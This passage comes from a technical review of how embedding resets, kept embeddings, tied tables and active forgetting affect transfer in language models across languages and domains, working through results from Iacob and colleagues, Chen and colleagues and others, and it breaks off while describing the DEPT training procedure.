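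Continued pretraining raised the average score of models with reset embeddings by 16 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for models with French or Japanese word order. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that continued pretraining improves embedding alignment least. On the task of rating how similar two sentences are, continued pretraining raised the reset model's correlation with human ratings from 0.06 to 0.77, against 0.89 for the undamaged model. The reset models started well below the word-order models and were still below them when training stopped, but they were recovering fast.

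Fifteen million tokens is also very little text for training new embeddings. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so each appeared about 300 times on average, and most appeared far less often. Artetxe and colleagues trained their new embeddings for far longer, which probably explains much of why their method worked. But the shorter run is the realistic one for a language with as little text as Yiddish.

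GLUE is also a weak test of word order. Models trained on randomly shuffled sentences still reached 82% on its largest inference task, compared with 88% for normal English, so most of that task requires little information beyond which words are present. On CoLA, where a model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, French word order lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.16, and continued pretraining raised it only to 0.45.

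Wu and colleagues also tested whether a better tokeniser makes up for losing the embeddings. They compared three English tokenisers with a French and a Dutch one, which break many English words into awkward fragments (the Dutch one splits "tragedy" into "trage d y"). All five models started from reset embeddings and averaged between 0.65 and 0.67 after continued pretraining. With so little data, losing the old embeddings outweighed any difference in how well the tokenisers suited English.

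Word order appears much less important in Wu and colleagues' experiments than in Deshpande and colleagues', mainly because the tests differ. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples in the new order, so the body could learn directly from them. Deshpande and colleagues provided labels only in the old order, so their models had to learn without direct supervision how the two languages corresponded.

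### Transfer without shared tokens

BERT transfers between English and Fake-English even though they share no ordinary tokens, yet RoBERTa performs very poorly on English after its embeddings are shuffled. These results are compatible because the body depends on where a token's vector lies, not on whether two languages share the token. Bilingual BERT trained its body and both sets of vectors together for two million steps, which gave the vectors time to settle in matching places. In *Oolong*, a body that was already trained received vectors that did not fit it, and there was little text to adjust them. Shared tokens guarantee that some vectors fit from the start, but without them the fit has to come from training, and whether training achieves it depends on the model and the data.

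### Next-token models

Training has been much worse at producing this fit in decoders, which predict the next token. Kallini and colleagues' bilingual decoders, described earlier, lost almost all transfer when the two languages shared no tokens. But when their English–Arabic model shared only the half of the overlapping tokens whose meanings were most alike, it scored 61.1% on XNLI in Arabic, about as well as with full overlap. These tokens made up just a tenth of the Arabic text. Sharing the half whose meanings were least alike gave 49.4%, still far better than no overlap, so sharing tokens apparently helps even when their meanings differ.

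Real language pairs still differ in grammar and content, so clones provide a cleaner test. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained decoders with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings on English books, assigning each passage to one of two clones. With an even split, perplexity was 26.1. A model trained on half as much text, all in ordinary English, reached 25.3, so adding the second clone's text made the model slightly worse.

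An uneven split worked better than an even one. When 90% of the text was in one clone, perplexity on the rarer clone was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that small share alone. The average cosine similarity between matching token vectors was 0.28, compared with 0.02 for the even split. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish whether imbalance has the same effect in real languages.

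Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested whether a model can use a fact in one clone after learning it in the other. They added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as what a fictitious company sells, and controlled how often each appeared in each clone. Their score is 100% if reading a fact in one clone helps the model answer questions in the other as much as reading it there would, and 0% if it doesn't help at all. A model with 360 million parameters scored −2.6% and one with 7 billion scored −1.5%, both effectively zero. The two clones' embeddings had similar geometry, and a linear map could largely align them, but matching tokens did not lie near each other.

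Gaber and colleagues then changed the alignment directly. They tied some or all of each token's vector to its counterpart's, so that training updated both together. Tying 20% of the vector raised the score to 8.6%, tying 50% raised it to 82.7%, and tying all of it brought the score close to 100%. Starting each pair of vectors at identical values without tying them gave only 78.6%, because training gradually pulled the pairs apart. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that alignment causes transfer, at least between clones.

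Grammatical rules can also fail to transfer. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders on English with or without sentences that show that a verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun. They then froze the body and trained the embeddings on more English that contained no such sentences. Having seen the revealing sentences earlier raised accuracy on this rule by 5.5 points when the token numbers stayed the same, but by only 0.8 points when the second batch of English used entirely new numbers. Like the re-embedded English body of Artetxe and colleagues, the body given new token numbers had lost the use of a rule in the language it was trained on.

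Keeping 1,000 tokens in common, less than 2% of the vocabulary, restored the full gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this a minimal bridge, but those tokens make up 60% of the running text, so the body still received familiar vectors most of the time. The gains are also small. Even the best of these models chose the right verb only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It is unclear why BERT copes so much better without shared tokens. Its training mixes in random tokens from both languages, which next-token training does not, but removing this alone hardly hurt Dufter and Schütze's model. The experiments also differ in training length, model size and data. In Dufter and Schütze's runs, the representations of the two languages aligned only late in training, so training may have ended too early for some decoders.

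### What a copy of English leaves out

Experiments with clones cannot detect false matches between words, because every token in a clone has exactly one counterpart with the same meaning. Real languages divide up meanings differently, and words with the same spelling can mean different things, as with *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained Dutch–English decoders and found that sharing a vector across the two languages made such words easier to predict, just as it did for words like *winter* that mean the same in both. The benefit came mainly from how often the model had seen the word, regardless of its meaning.

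A clone also describes the same world as the original. Real corpora in two languages cover different people, laws, foods and news, so some knowledge needed for the target never appears in the source. The corpora also differ in quality and genre. When Dufter and Schütze used one half of the New Testament for English and the other half for Fake-English, the multilinguality score dropped from 0.70 to 0.25. Deshpande and colleagues found that taking one language's text from the web and the other's from Wikipedia, instead of both from Wikipedia, lowered scores for recognising names by up to 17 points, even though the languages differed only in script.

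Results on clones can be treated as an upper limit for real languages only when the real pair has no tokens in common. Real pairs usually share names, numbers and loanwords, and one of Gaber and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models scored 5.9% on a real pair, more than the clones did. To make Arabic share tokens with English, they also replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary and spelled the remaining words in Latin letters. This raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to at most 12.6%, while complete tying had brought the clones close to 100%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the crude word-by-word translation, and some to differences in grammar, meaning and content, which are absent between clones.

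## Models trained on one source, with embeddings reset or kept

Experiments with clones of English don't show how well a body trained on real Swahili, or on real court opinions, transfers to other data. The most direct evidence is in an appendix to the paper by Iacob and colleagues. They trained separate models on a single language or a single kind of text, then trained each one further on a mixture of all the sources, once with new random embeddings and once with the embeddings it already had. They used the comparison as a baseline for their own method, which trains one body on many sources, and discuss it in only a few paragraphs.

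### One source, then the mixture

The domains come from The Pile, and Iacob and colleagues report models for eight of them: Common Crawl (general web pages), PubMed Central (biomedical papers), arXiv (scientific papers), GitHub (code), FreeLaw (court opinions), Stack Exchange (questions and answers, many about programming), Wikipedia, and the set of generated mathematics problems. These models have 24 blocks of width 1,024, with about 298 million parameters in the body and 51 million in the embedding table.

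The language data comes from MC4, a collection of web pages sorted by language, and covers Chinese, Urdu, Malay, Italian, Serbian, Latin, English and Swahili. Each language model has 12 blocks and an embedding table more than twice the size of its body.

All the models tie their input and output embeddings. They represent word order with a fixed penalty on attention to distant tokens instead of a learned position table, so resetting the embeddings changes only the token vectors.

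Each single-source model trained on the same number of tokens from its source as the multi-source models had seen from that source. Multi-source training drew 4 of 16 domains, or 3 of 8 languages, at random for each round of 500 steps, which gave each domain about 3,400 steps and each language about 1,900 on average. If Iacob and colleagues matched the token counts to the actual draws, as their description suggests, some single-source models trained for much longer than others.

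Continued pretraining then ran for 2,400 steps on The Pile, with each part weighted by its size, or 1,200 steps on MC4, with the languages weighted equally. This is 15 to 19% of the total for a multi-source run, but a much larger share of a single-source model's training. Each step used about half a million tokens, so the Swahili model had trained on nearly 80 million tokens of Chinese before its test on Chinese. The scores therefore measure how far a model has adapted after a fixed amount of further training, not how it handles a language it has never seen.

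### With new embeddings, the source hardly matters

After the reset and the further training, the body trained on Swahili reached a perplexity of 69.9 on English, better than the 85.0 reached by the body trained on English itself. The Malay, Italian, Serbian and Urdu bodies also did better than the English one.

The gaps between bodies are almost the same whatever the test language. The English body's perplexity is 22 to 32% higher than the Swahili body's on all eight languages, including English, where it is 22% higher. The Italian body is 1 to 3% worse than the Malay body on every language, including Italian and its close relative Latin. Some of these bodies are therefore better starting points than others for every language tested. This doesn't show that Swahili is a good language to train on, because the bodies may have had different amounts of training, the web pages differ in quality,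 and chance could account for part of the gap.

Training a body on a domain gave it little advantage on that domain. The body trained on a source was the best one for that source in only three of eight cases (PubMed Central, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia), and there it beat the next-best body by just 1 to 3%. On court opinions, the FreeLaw body scored 21.5, which was worse than the Wikipedia body's 18.9 and worse than every other body except the mathematics one.

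Iacob and colleagues take this to mean that the single-source models had not learned better abstractions even for their own data. They may be right, but a body could also contain knowledge of court opinions that the model can't use with freshly learned embeddings. Artetxe and colleagues' English body lost most of its grammar when it received new English embeddings, so a body's performance with new embeddings may not show everything it had learned.

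Another comparison by Iacob and colleagues supports this second reading. They reset the embeddings of Pythia-410M, an open model trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile, more than a hundred times as many as were used to train any single-source model. After the same 2,400 steps, its perplexity averaged 30.3 over the test sets, compared with 33.9 for the Wikipedia body. With its original embeddings and no further training, Pythia-410M averaged 10.9.

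Iacob and colleagues conclude that Pythia's long training mainly improved its embeddings. It seems at least as likely that 2,400 steps are too few to learn embeddings that make full use of a good body, in which case the reset test makes strong and mediocre bodies look alike. Pythia also has separate input and output embedding tables, so it had more to relearn. With the smaller Pythia-160M, Iacob and colleagues could not get the reset run to work and left it out.

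### The mathematics body

Seven of the eight domain bodies averaged between 33.9 and 39.3 after the reset. The mathematics body averaged 226.9 and was the worst on every test set, with 559.4 on European Parliament proceedings and 543.9 on philosophy papers.

The body trained on mathematics problems was the worst starting point even for mathematics. It reached 7.3, while the other seven, including the one trained on court opinions, reached 4.8 or 4.9. Poor access to the body through new embeddings can't fully explain this, since the same procedure worked for the other bodies.

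The likely cause is narrow training data. The mathematics problems use less than a quarter of the vocabulary, so a body can predict them well without learning much of what ordinary prose requires. The GitHub body, trained on code with English comments and documentation, averaged 37.4, so formal text is not an obstacle in itself. The mathematics body may even be a worse starting point than an untrained one, but the comparison doesn't include an untrained body.

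Chinese stands out similarly among the languages. The Chinese body averaged 101.6, about twice the Swahili body's 50.1. On Chinese itself, it scored 187.8, while the other bodies scored between 79 and 105. Chinese web pages are hardly a narrow source, so this may have been a poor run.

### Keeping the old embeddings

Each cell in the table gives the perplexity with reset embeddings before the arrow and with kept embeddings after it. "Average" is the figure Iacob and colleagues report, which for The Pile includes a set of chat logs that no model was trained on. The last column is calculated from the individual scores and leaves out those logs and the model's own source.

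| Trained on | Own source | Average | Other sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 54.4 → 30.8 | 36.1 → 62.3 | 30.0 → 63.2 |
| PubMed Central | 14.8 → 10.1 | 34.7 → 29.9 | 30.9 → 26.5 |
| arXiv | 10.5 → 7.4 | 34.7 → 32.8 | 32.1 → 29.4 |
| GitHub | 5.8 → 3.9 | 37.4 → 37.1 | 34.0 → 37.2 |
| FreeLaw | 21.5 → 10.1 | 39.3 → 32.2 | 34.9 → 29.2 |
| Stack Exchange | 15.5 → 9.3 | 34.6 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 27.7 |
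| Wikipedia | 34.8 → 18.6 | 33.9 → 28.9 | 29.7 → 24.9 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 → 4.4 | 226.9 → 113.8 | 192.2 → 100.4 |
| Chinese | 187.8 → 33.3 | 101.6 → 62.6 | 89.3 → 66.8 |
| Urdu | 27.5 → 12.7 | 57.5 → 63.1 | 61.8 → 70.3 |
| Malay | 58.0 → 27.8 | 50.1 → 46.7 | 48.9 → 49.4 |
| Italian | 51.0 → 24.4 | 51.3 → 48.2 | 51.4 → 51.6 |
| Serbian | 44.9 → 20.2 | 52.9 → 52.6 | 54.1 → 57.2 |
| Latin | 46.0 → 20.1 | 62.4 → 53.7 | 64.7 → 58.5 |
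| English | 85.0 → 86.2 | 62.6 → 323.9 | 59.4 → 357.9 |
| Swahili | 39.0 → 17.8 | 50.1 → 47.9 | 51.7 → 52.2 |

Keeping the embeddings immediately restored the specialist models' advantage on their own sources. Perplexity there fell by a third to a half for the domains and by more than half for every language except English. Keeping the embeddings also improved overall average perplexity for 13 of the 16 models. The average got moderately worse for the Urdu model and far worse for the Common Crawl and English models.

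Iacob and colleagues say that embeddings trained on one dataset work well for that dataset but "fail to generalize". Their evidence is that models trained on many sources, also with their embeddings kept, had averages 27 to 31% lower than the best single-source model. This shows, unsurprisingly, that embeddings trained on many sources work better across sources. A better test of whether specialised embeddings generalise is to compare a single-source model that keeps its embeddings with the same model after a reset, on data from other sources.

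By that test, the claim is wrong for most of the domains. Six of the eight models did better on the other fifteen parts of The Pile with their old embeddings than with new ones. Keeping the old embeddings helped most when the new text resembled the text they were trained on. Keeping those from PubMed Central lowered perplexity from 27.9 to 17.7 on the abstracts of biomedical papers and from 35.5 to 23.2 on descriptions of health research grants, but only from 50.3 to 46.4 on old books.

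By contrast, the GitHub model fits the claim well. Its embeddings helped on only one of the other fifteen parts, Stack Exchange, where perplexity fell from 16.5 to 13.3. On the research grants, perplexity rose from 38.9 to 47.6. The model's overall average still improved slightly because of its gains on code and the chat logs, so the average alone would be misleading.

### Leaving out each model's own language

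The averages are even more misleading for languages. Six of the eight models improved on average, but only the Chinese and Latin models improved when the language each was trained on is excluded. The Malay, Italian and Swahili models barely changed, and the Serbian and Urdu models got worse.

The Italian model's average perplexity was about the same whether its embeddings were reset or kept, because gains on some languages offset losses on others. Keeping the old embeddings lowered perplexity on English (71.8 to 59.6) and Latin (38.2 to 35.8), but raised it on Chinese (81.3 to 91.4), Urdu (25.1 to 27.4) and Serbian (43.8 to 46.9). The next table gives the percentage change in perplexity from resetting to keeping for six of the models. Negative numbers mean that keeping was better.

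| Trained on | English | Italian | Latin | Malay | Swahili | Serbian | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | −17 | own | −6 | 0 | +2 | +7 | +9 | +12 |
| Malay | −16 | −4 | +2 | own | −2 | +10 | +5 | +14 |
| Swahili | −17 | −3 | +2 | −4 | own | +9 | +6 | +16 |
| Latin | −20 | −21 | own | −7 | −5 | −5 | +2 | −4 |
| Serbian | −5 | 0 | +6 | +7 | +7 | own | +9 | +16 |
| Urdu | −3 | +11 | +16 | +7 | +13 | +18 | own | +32 |

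All six models improved on English. Web pages in any language contain English names, menus and quotations, so the training pages probably included English tokens often enough for the models to learn useful vectors for them. Even the Swahili pages use over two thirds of the multilingual vocabulary, far more than Swahili alone could require, which supports this explanation.

Script seems to matter too. The Italian, Malay and Swahili models, all trained on text in the Latin alphabet, gained or lost little on each other's languages and lost 5 to 16% on Serbian, Urdu and Chinese. The Urdu model, the only one of the six trained on Arabic script, lost on everything but English. The Latin model is an exception, with gains almost everywhere. Pages that a web collection labels as Latin probably include plenty of text in modern languages, which may explain those gains.

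So the claim is partly right for languages. Embeddings trained on one language help a model transfer to languages that share its tokens, but hinder transfer to languages that don't.

However, the kept runs used half the learning rate, which could also explain part of this pattern. A lower rate makes a model learn new languages and forget its old one more slowly, so by itself it would tend to produce good scores on the model's own language and poor ones on Chinese. Separating the effect of the lower rate from that of keeping the embeddings would require a kept run at the full rate. Every figure also appears to come from a single run, so differences of a few percent are unreliable.

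### How training moves the vector of an absent token

There is still good reason to expect old embeddings to be harmful for tokens that the source lacks, because of how a model with tied embeddings learns.

Suppose the body has processed "thanks for all the" and produced the vector *h* at the last position. The score and probability of each token *j*, whose embedding is *e*ⱼ, are then:

score *l*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ · *h*,  *p*ⱼ = exp(*l*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*l*ₖ).

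If the correct next token is *t*, the loss is −log *p*ₜ, which equals −*l*ₜ + log Σₖ exp(*l*ₖ). Its derivative with respect to the score *l*ⱼ is *p*ⱼ, minus 1 if *j* is the target. The derivative of *l*ⱼ with respect to *e*ⱼ is just *h*. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for each token's vector:

gradient for *e*ⱼ = (*p*ⱼ − 1[*j* is the target]) × *h*.

Training moves each token's vector against its gradient. Suppose the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.6, "time" 0.3 and some Greek token 0.1, and "fish" is correct. Before scaling by the learning rate, training adds 0.4*h* to the vector for "fish" and subtracts 0.3*h* from the vector for "time" and 0.1*h* from the vector for the Greek token, so the three changes add up to zero.

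Over the whole training text, the average gradient for token *j* is

E[*p*ⱼ *h*] − *f*ⱼ × E[*h* when *j* is the target],

where *f*ⱼ is how often *j* is the correct answer. The first term pushes the token's vector away from the hidden states and the second pulls it back towards those that precede the token. For a common token they roughly balance. For a token that never occurs, *f*ⱼ is zero and only the push remains. Rare tokens are in between, since the push comes at every position and the pull only once in a long while.

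This push should be harmless under plain gradient descent, because it is proportional to *p*ⱼ, which falls towards zero as the model learns never to predict the token. But Iacob and colleagues, like nearly everyone, used a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients for the same weight. A token's embedding can therefore move about as far with tiny gradients as with large ones.

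Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that with plain gradient descent the movements cancel, as in the example, and the average of all the vectors stays where it is. With Adam they no longer cancel, and the whole vocabulary drifts away from the origin. In nine settings with models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the average vector was 63 to 82% as long as the typical vector. Giving all tokens the same scaling reduced this to 1 to 3% and raised the correlation between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. The test loss changed by no more than 0.06, so a model can have badly distorted embeddings with little effect on its overall score.

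In a model with separate input and output tables, this displacement affects only the output vectors. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the input vector of a token that never occurs in training stays near its starting value, or shrinks if training uses weight decay. In a tied model, the body receives the displaced vector when the Greek token appears in a text. Training has pushed the vectors of all the absent tokens in much the same direction, so the body has trouble telling them apart at first.

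The effect should be strong in the single-source models because their training was short. Lopardo and colleagues tracked the first 1,000 training steps of a tied model and found that about 70% of the learning signal reaching the shared embedding table came from the output side.

### Under-trained tokens in other models

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the push by removing it. They trained a six-layer next-token model on Wikipedia articles and grouped the rarest 20% of the vocabulary separately. In ordinary training, the vectors for these rare tokens moved away from the rest first, and the other vectors followed.

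They then split the gradient for rare tokens into the pull and two kinds of push, one from positions where the correct token was common and one from positions where it was another rare token. Blocking only the second kind left perplexity on rare tokens at 645, while blocking the first kind lowered it to about a tenth of that. In a longer experiment, a refined version of the method lowered rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75 while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

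That last figure helps explain why a specialised model can appear undamaged. Rare tokens make up so little of the source text that damage to them barely changes the average. The damage starts to matter when the target is a language where those tokens are common.

Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens in finished models. They averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, then ranked the rest of the vocabulary by closeness to that average or, for untied models, by the length of the input vector. They prompted the model to repeat the top 2% and counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. In most models, 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained by this test.

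These tokens typically come from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokeniser were both trained on The Pile, and 10 of the model's 993 candidates failed the test. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but was trained on other data, and 178 failed. A model trained on one source with a shared multilingual vocabulary is an extreme case of this mismatch.

Land and Bartolo also compared OLMo's vectors with token counts from its training data. Their indicators of under-training tracked token frequency all the way from absent tokens to the most common, so under-training is a matter of degree. *MUTANT* (2025) used a similar method on billion-parameter models with tied embeddings. It added dummy tokens that never occurred in training and flagged the real tokens nearest to them as possibly under-trained. A standard tokeniser produced far more flagged tokens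 than one that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word tokens.

### Where the mechanism fits and where it fails

The push explains fairly well why the kept embeddings did worse than random ones on Chinese, Urdu and Serbian. Tokens from these languages are the least likely to appear on an Italian or Swahili web page.

This explanation does not fit the mathematics model. The model's training source lacks 78% of the vocabulary, yet keeping the embeddings halved its average perplexity, so the displaced vectors evidently recovered. This is plausible because an absent token has a probability close to zero the first time it is the correct answer, which makes the gradient on its vector nearly as large as *h*. The body also still had usable vectors for digits, letters and common words, much like the small set of shared tokens that restored transfer in Yamaguchi and colleagues' work.

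The English model is a bigger problem. With its embeddings kept, it had a perplexity of 1,142 on Chinese, 409 on Serbian and 169 on Swahili after further training on all three languages. Missing tokens can't be the cause, because the English pages use 247,720 of the 250,112 tokens, more than the pages of any other language. They leave out only 2,392 tokens, while the Swahili pages leave out 79,128, and the Swahili model adapted without trouble.

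The rarity of Chinese characters in English text does not explain the English model's poor result on Chinese. A model learns little more about a character that appears a handful of times in a billion tokens than about one that never appears, but Chinese characters must be just as rare on Italian pages, and the Italian model reached 91.4 on Chinese. Rarity also does not explain why the English model scored 86.2 on English, worse than the 58.3 reached by the Swahili model with its own old embeddings. A model trained first on English alone and then on a mixture that included English should not do worse on English than one trained first on Swahili, so something probably went wrong in the English model's run.

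After a reset, the English body scored almost exactly the same as the Latin one on every language, which suggests that the problem lay in the embedding table or the second stage of training, not in the body. One possible cause is a known instability that Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trace to the same drift of the embeddings. The average token score equals the average output vector multiplied by *h*, so as the vectors drift in a common direction, the scores can grow until rounding errors derail the training. A reset would remove the drift. Stollenwerk and colleagues saw the failure in models with and without tied embeddings, but at high learning rates, so it is only a possibility here.

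The Common Crawl model with kept embeddings is harder to judge. It had the lowest perplexity in the comparison on web pages (30.8), and it also improved on Wikipedia and a technology news forum. It did much worse elsewhere, with 32.2 on code, where resetting the embeddings gave 5.9, and 294.4 on European Parliament text, where resetting them gave 44.4. On mathematics it reached 19.6, while the other seven models with kept embeddings all reached 5.0 or less.

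A gap in the web-text model's vocabulary is unlikely to explain its scores, since models trained only on court opinions or encyclopedia articles learned code and mathematics quickly with their old embeddings. The halved learning rate is also an unlikely explanation, because those models used it too. The web-text model's scores suggest that it barely trained on the mixture. If so, the two most severe cases of harm from old embeddings, which make up most of the evidence for serious harm, may be accidents of single runs.

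### Separate tables for input and output

If tying carries the damage from the output to the input, separate embedding tables should help. Chung, Févry and colleagues had tried this earlier, for other reasons, in *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They started from multilingual BERT and measured transfer to other languages after fine-tuning on English tasks.

Giving the model a second table of the same size did little. The average over six tasks rose from 62.3 to 62.7, with gains on some tasks and losses on others, and pretraining required 92 million more parameters. But separate tables can also have different widths, which helped much more. Chung and colleagues kept the input vectors at 128 numbers per token and widened the output vectors from 128 to 768 and then 3,072. The average rose from 56.6 to 60.2 and then 61.8. Fine-tuning discards the output table,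 so all three models had the same number of parameters when tested, and the benefit must have come from how the wider table changed the rest of the model during pretraining.

Chung and colleagues think a narrow output table forces the last layers of the body to specialise in predicting hidden tokens. To check, they removed layers from the top. With the narrowest table, removing the last layer improved accuracy on XNLI and removing a few more made little difference, so those layers contributed nothing that transferred. With the widest table, each layer they removed lowered accuracy. The wider table also made it easier to match English sentences with their German translations using the body's vectors, particularly those in the upper layers.

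RemBERT uses the parameters saved on its input embeddings for a larger body. It averaged 75.4 on a multilingual benchmark. XLM-R, which is about the same size during fine-tuning and was trained on 3.5 times as many tokens, averaged 71.4.

These were masked models, whose output tables weren't needed afterwards. A next-token model has to keep its output table, so the extra parameters of a separate table remain, and the benefit is uncertain at small scale. *onóna* (2026) reports that a model with 142 million parameters ended with a loss 0.009 higher when it had a separate output table. Small models such as Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 still tie their embeddings, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). The derivation predicts that in an untied model, the old input vectors for absent tokens would be only untrained, and no worse to start from than random ones. Iacob and colleagues' single-source models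 can't test that because they are all tied.

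## Training one body with separate or repeatedly reset embeddings

Each single-source body was trained with only one embedding table before the reset. Some researchers try to prepare the body for such a change during pretraining, either by repeatedly resetting its embeddings or by using a separate table for each data source.

### Active forgetting

Artetxe and colleagues' method of learning new embeddings for a frozen body needs a lot of text. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) measured how much in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*. They discarded the embeddings of an English RoBERTa and relearned them from English samples of between a thousand and ten billion tokens. With plenty of text, the model's accuracy on natural language inference returned to nearly 80%. Below about 10 million tokens, accuracy dropped steeply, reaching around 35% with the smallest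 samples, which is about chance level.

Their remedy, active forgetting, puts the body through the loss of its embeddings many times:

1. Train the whole model in the usual way for 1,000 steps.
2. Replace the token table with new random values, clear the optimiser's records for it and restart its learning-rate schedule.
3. Leave the body and its own schedule alone, and train everything for another 1,000 steps.
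4. Repeat until pretraining ends.

The loss jumps at every reset and then falls again as the new embedding table improves. Over 125,000 steps, the body is trained with about 125 tables, all for the same English vocabulary. The final table gets at most 1,000 steps of training, but each step covers 2,048 sequences. That is nearly enough for the model to match a standard one on English XNLI, where it scored 85.1% against 86.1%.

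Chen and colleagues then froze the body and learned embeddings for each new language from only 5 million tokens.

| Average over the new languages | Standard pretraining | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| MLQA F1 | 34.3 | 43.4 |
| XQuAD F1 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

Earlier work that adapted standard models with all the available text had averaged about 66% on XNLI, so the resets recovered roughly 70% of the accuracy lost to the shortage of text. The forgetting model also adapted faster, reaching 57.8% after 5,000 of the 125,000 adaptation steps, compared with 37.2% for the standard model.

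The paper's headline gains of 21%, 34% and 61% are averages of each language's percentage gain. Turkish, for example, counts as a 219% gain because its XQuAD score rose from 13.0 to 41.4. The average scores rose by less, 18%, 27% and 36%, which is still a lot for a change that needs no extra data.

Languages far from English benefited most. On XNLI, Thai rose from 35.3% to 59.7% and Arabic from 41.2% to 59.5%, but German only from 62.2% to 68.5%. Swahili gained only four points and Vietnamese lost three, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the Latin alphabet that both share with English. But a frozen body receives only vectors, so the cause may instead be something that often accompanies the script, such as English names and phrases in the text.

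### Why older bodies resist new embeddings

Chen and colleagues suspect that a standard body learns shortcuts that depend on particular embedding vectors, and that repeatedly resetting the embeddings forces a body to learn more abstract reasoning. They did not test for abstraction directly. A study of OLMo 2, a family of open next-token models with public checkpoints, suggests a more mundane possibility.

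Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, froze the bodies of checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining and trained new embeddings for each over 300 short steps. Later checkpoints did worse. Compared with the checkpoint at 40,000 steps, the loss was 0.11 higher at 100,000 steps and 0.22 higher at 300,000, making perplexity 11% and 25% higher. One possible explanation is that the body had become less able to learn.

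Nakatsuka and Kubo traced most of the lag to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. OLMo 2 applies it to nearly everything except the input embedding table, which therefore keeps growing. This causes two problems for a new table:

- Its values start at the scale of the old table, so a fixed learning rate changes them by a smaller fraction at each step.
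- Weight decay shrinks the factors that scale the output of each layer, so that the raw embedding vectors come to dominate what the second layer receives. Their share rose from 18% at 40,000 steps to 92% at 100,000. The body gets used to the statistics of those vectors, and random values don't have them.

To remove both problems, Nakatsuka and Kubo scaled the learning rate to the table and built the new table from the old vectors, assigned to tokens at random. The older checkpoints then learned faster than the young one, with losses 0.08 to 0.12 lower. When each checkpoint used its best learning rate, they were about level. Training small networks from scratch with and without weight decay on the table confirmed the role of weight decay. With it, the first problem almost disappeared and the second shrank to about a quarter of its size, but pretraining loss rose by 0.04 to 0.06.

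Active forgetting could work partly by preventing this habituation. A table that is never more than 1,000 steps old has little time to grow or develop unusual statistics, so a new random table resembles those the body was trained with. Nobody seems to have checked this. A simple test would be to give Chen and colleagues' standard model a table of reshuffled old vectors and measure how much of its gap with the forgetting model closes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reshuffled vectors were no better than random ones for RoBERTa after continued pretraining, so the explanation may not carry over from OLMo 2 to the masked models that Chen and colleagues used.

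Nakatsuka and Kubo's result held when they trained the body along with the embeddings at a very low learning rate, but not at ten times that rate. At the higher rate, older checkpoints fell behind by 0.11 and 0.21 even with reshuffled vectors and a scaled learning rate, so some of the difficulty is then in the body itself.

### Resets in next-token models

Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024) tested active forgetting on decoders with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*. They pretrained the models on Wikipedia in 12 languages for 150,000 steps and reset the embeddings every 10,000 steps. To adapt the models to 14 more languages, they added 16,000 tokens to the 32,000-token vocabulary and trained only the new tokens' embeddings and the output head. This is a milder change than the full replacement that Chen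 and colleagues tested, because the old embeddings stayed in place.

Compared with standard pretraining followed by the same adaptation, active forgetting lowered perplexity by 3 to 4% on the 14 new languages and by 7 to 8% on 26 languages that appeared in neither pretraining nor adaptation. The gains were similar at all four sizes, which makes them somewhat more credible.

Aggarwal and colleagues also report that active forgetting did best on six of seven benchmarks, but the scores are too low to be very informative. On XCOPA, where a model picks the likelier of two causes or effects, the largest forgetting model scored 30.8% and the standard adapted one 28.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so both must often have failed to produce a valid answer. On Belebele, a reading test with four options, they scored 23.7% and 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The forgetting model did better at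 marking answers in XQuAD (0.31 against 0.26) but worse in MLQA, a very similar task (0.16 against 0.17). The unadapted standard model beat both on MLQA with 0.21.

Iacob and colleagues included active forgetting as a baseline for DEPT, resetting the embeddings every 500 steps. After a final reset and continued pretraining on eight languages, its average perplexity was 60.7. A standard model trained on the languages in proportion to their size reached 54.9. This was a hard test for active forgetting because pretraining lasted only 5,000 steps. The body was trained with ten embedding tables, compared with 125 in Chen and colleagues' version, and each table was trained on about a sixteenth as many sequences.

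### How DEPT trains one body on many sources

DEPT, short for Decoupled Embeddings for Pre-Training, borrows its structure from federated learning, in which several machines train copies of a model on their own data and exchange only weights. Each data source has its own worker. One round goes as follows:

1. Pick some of the sources at random: four of the sixteen domains of The Pile, or three of the eight languages of MC4.
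2. Send each chosen worker a copy of the current body.
3. Let each worker train its copy, together with a set of embeddings, for 500 steps on its own source.
4. Average the changes that the workers made to the body, and add the average to the old body.

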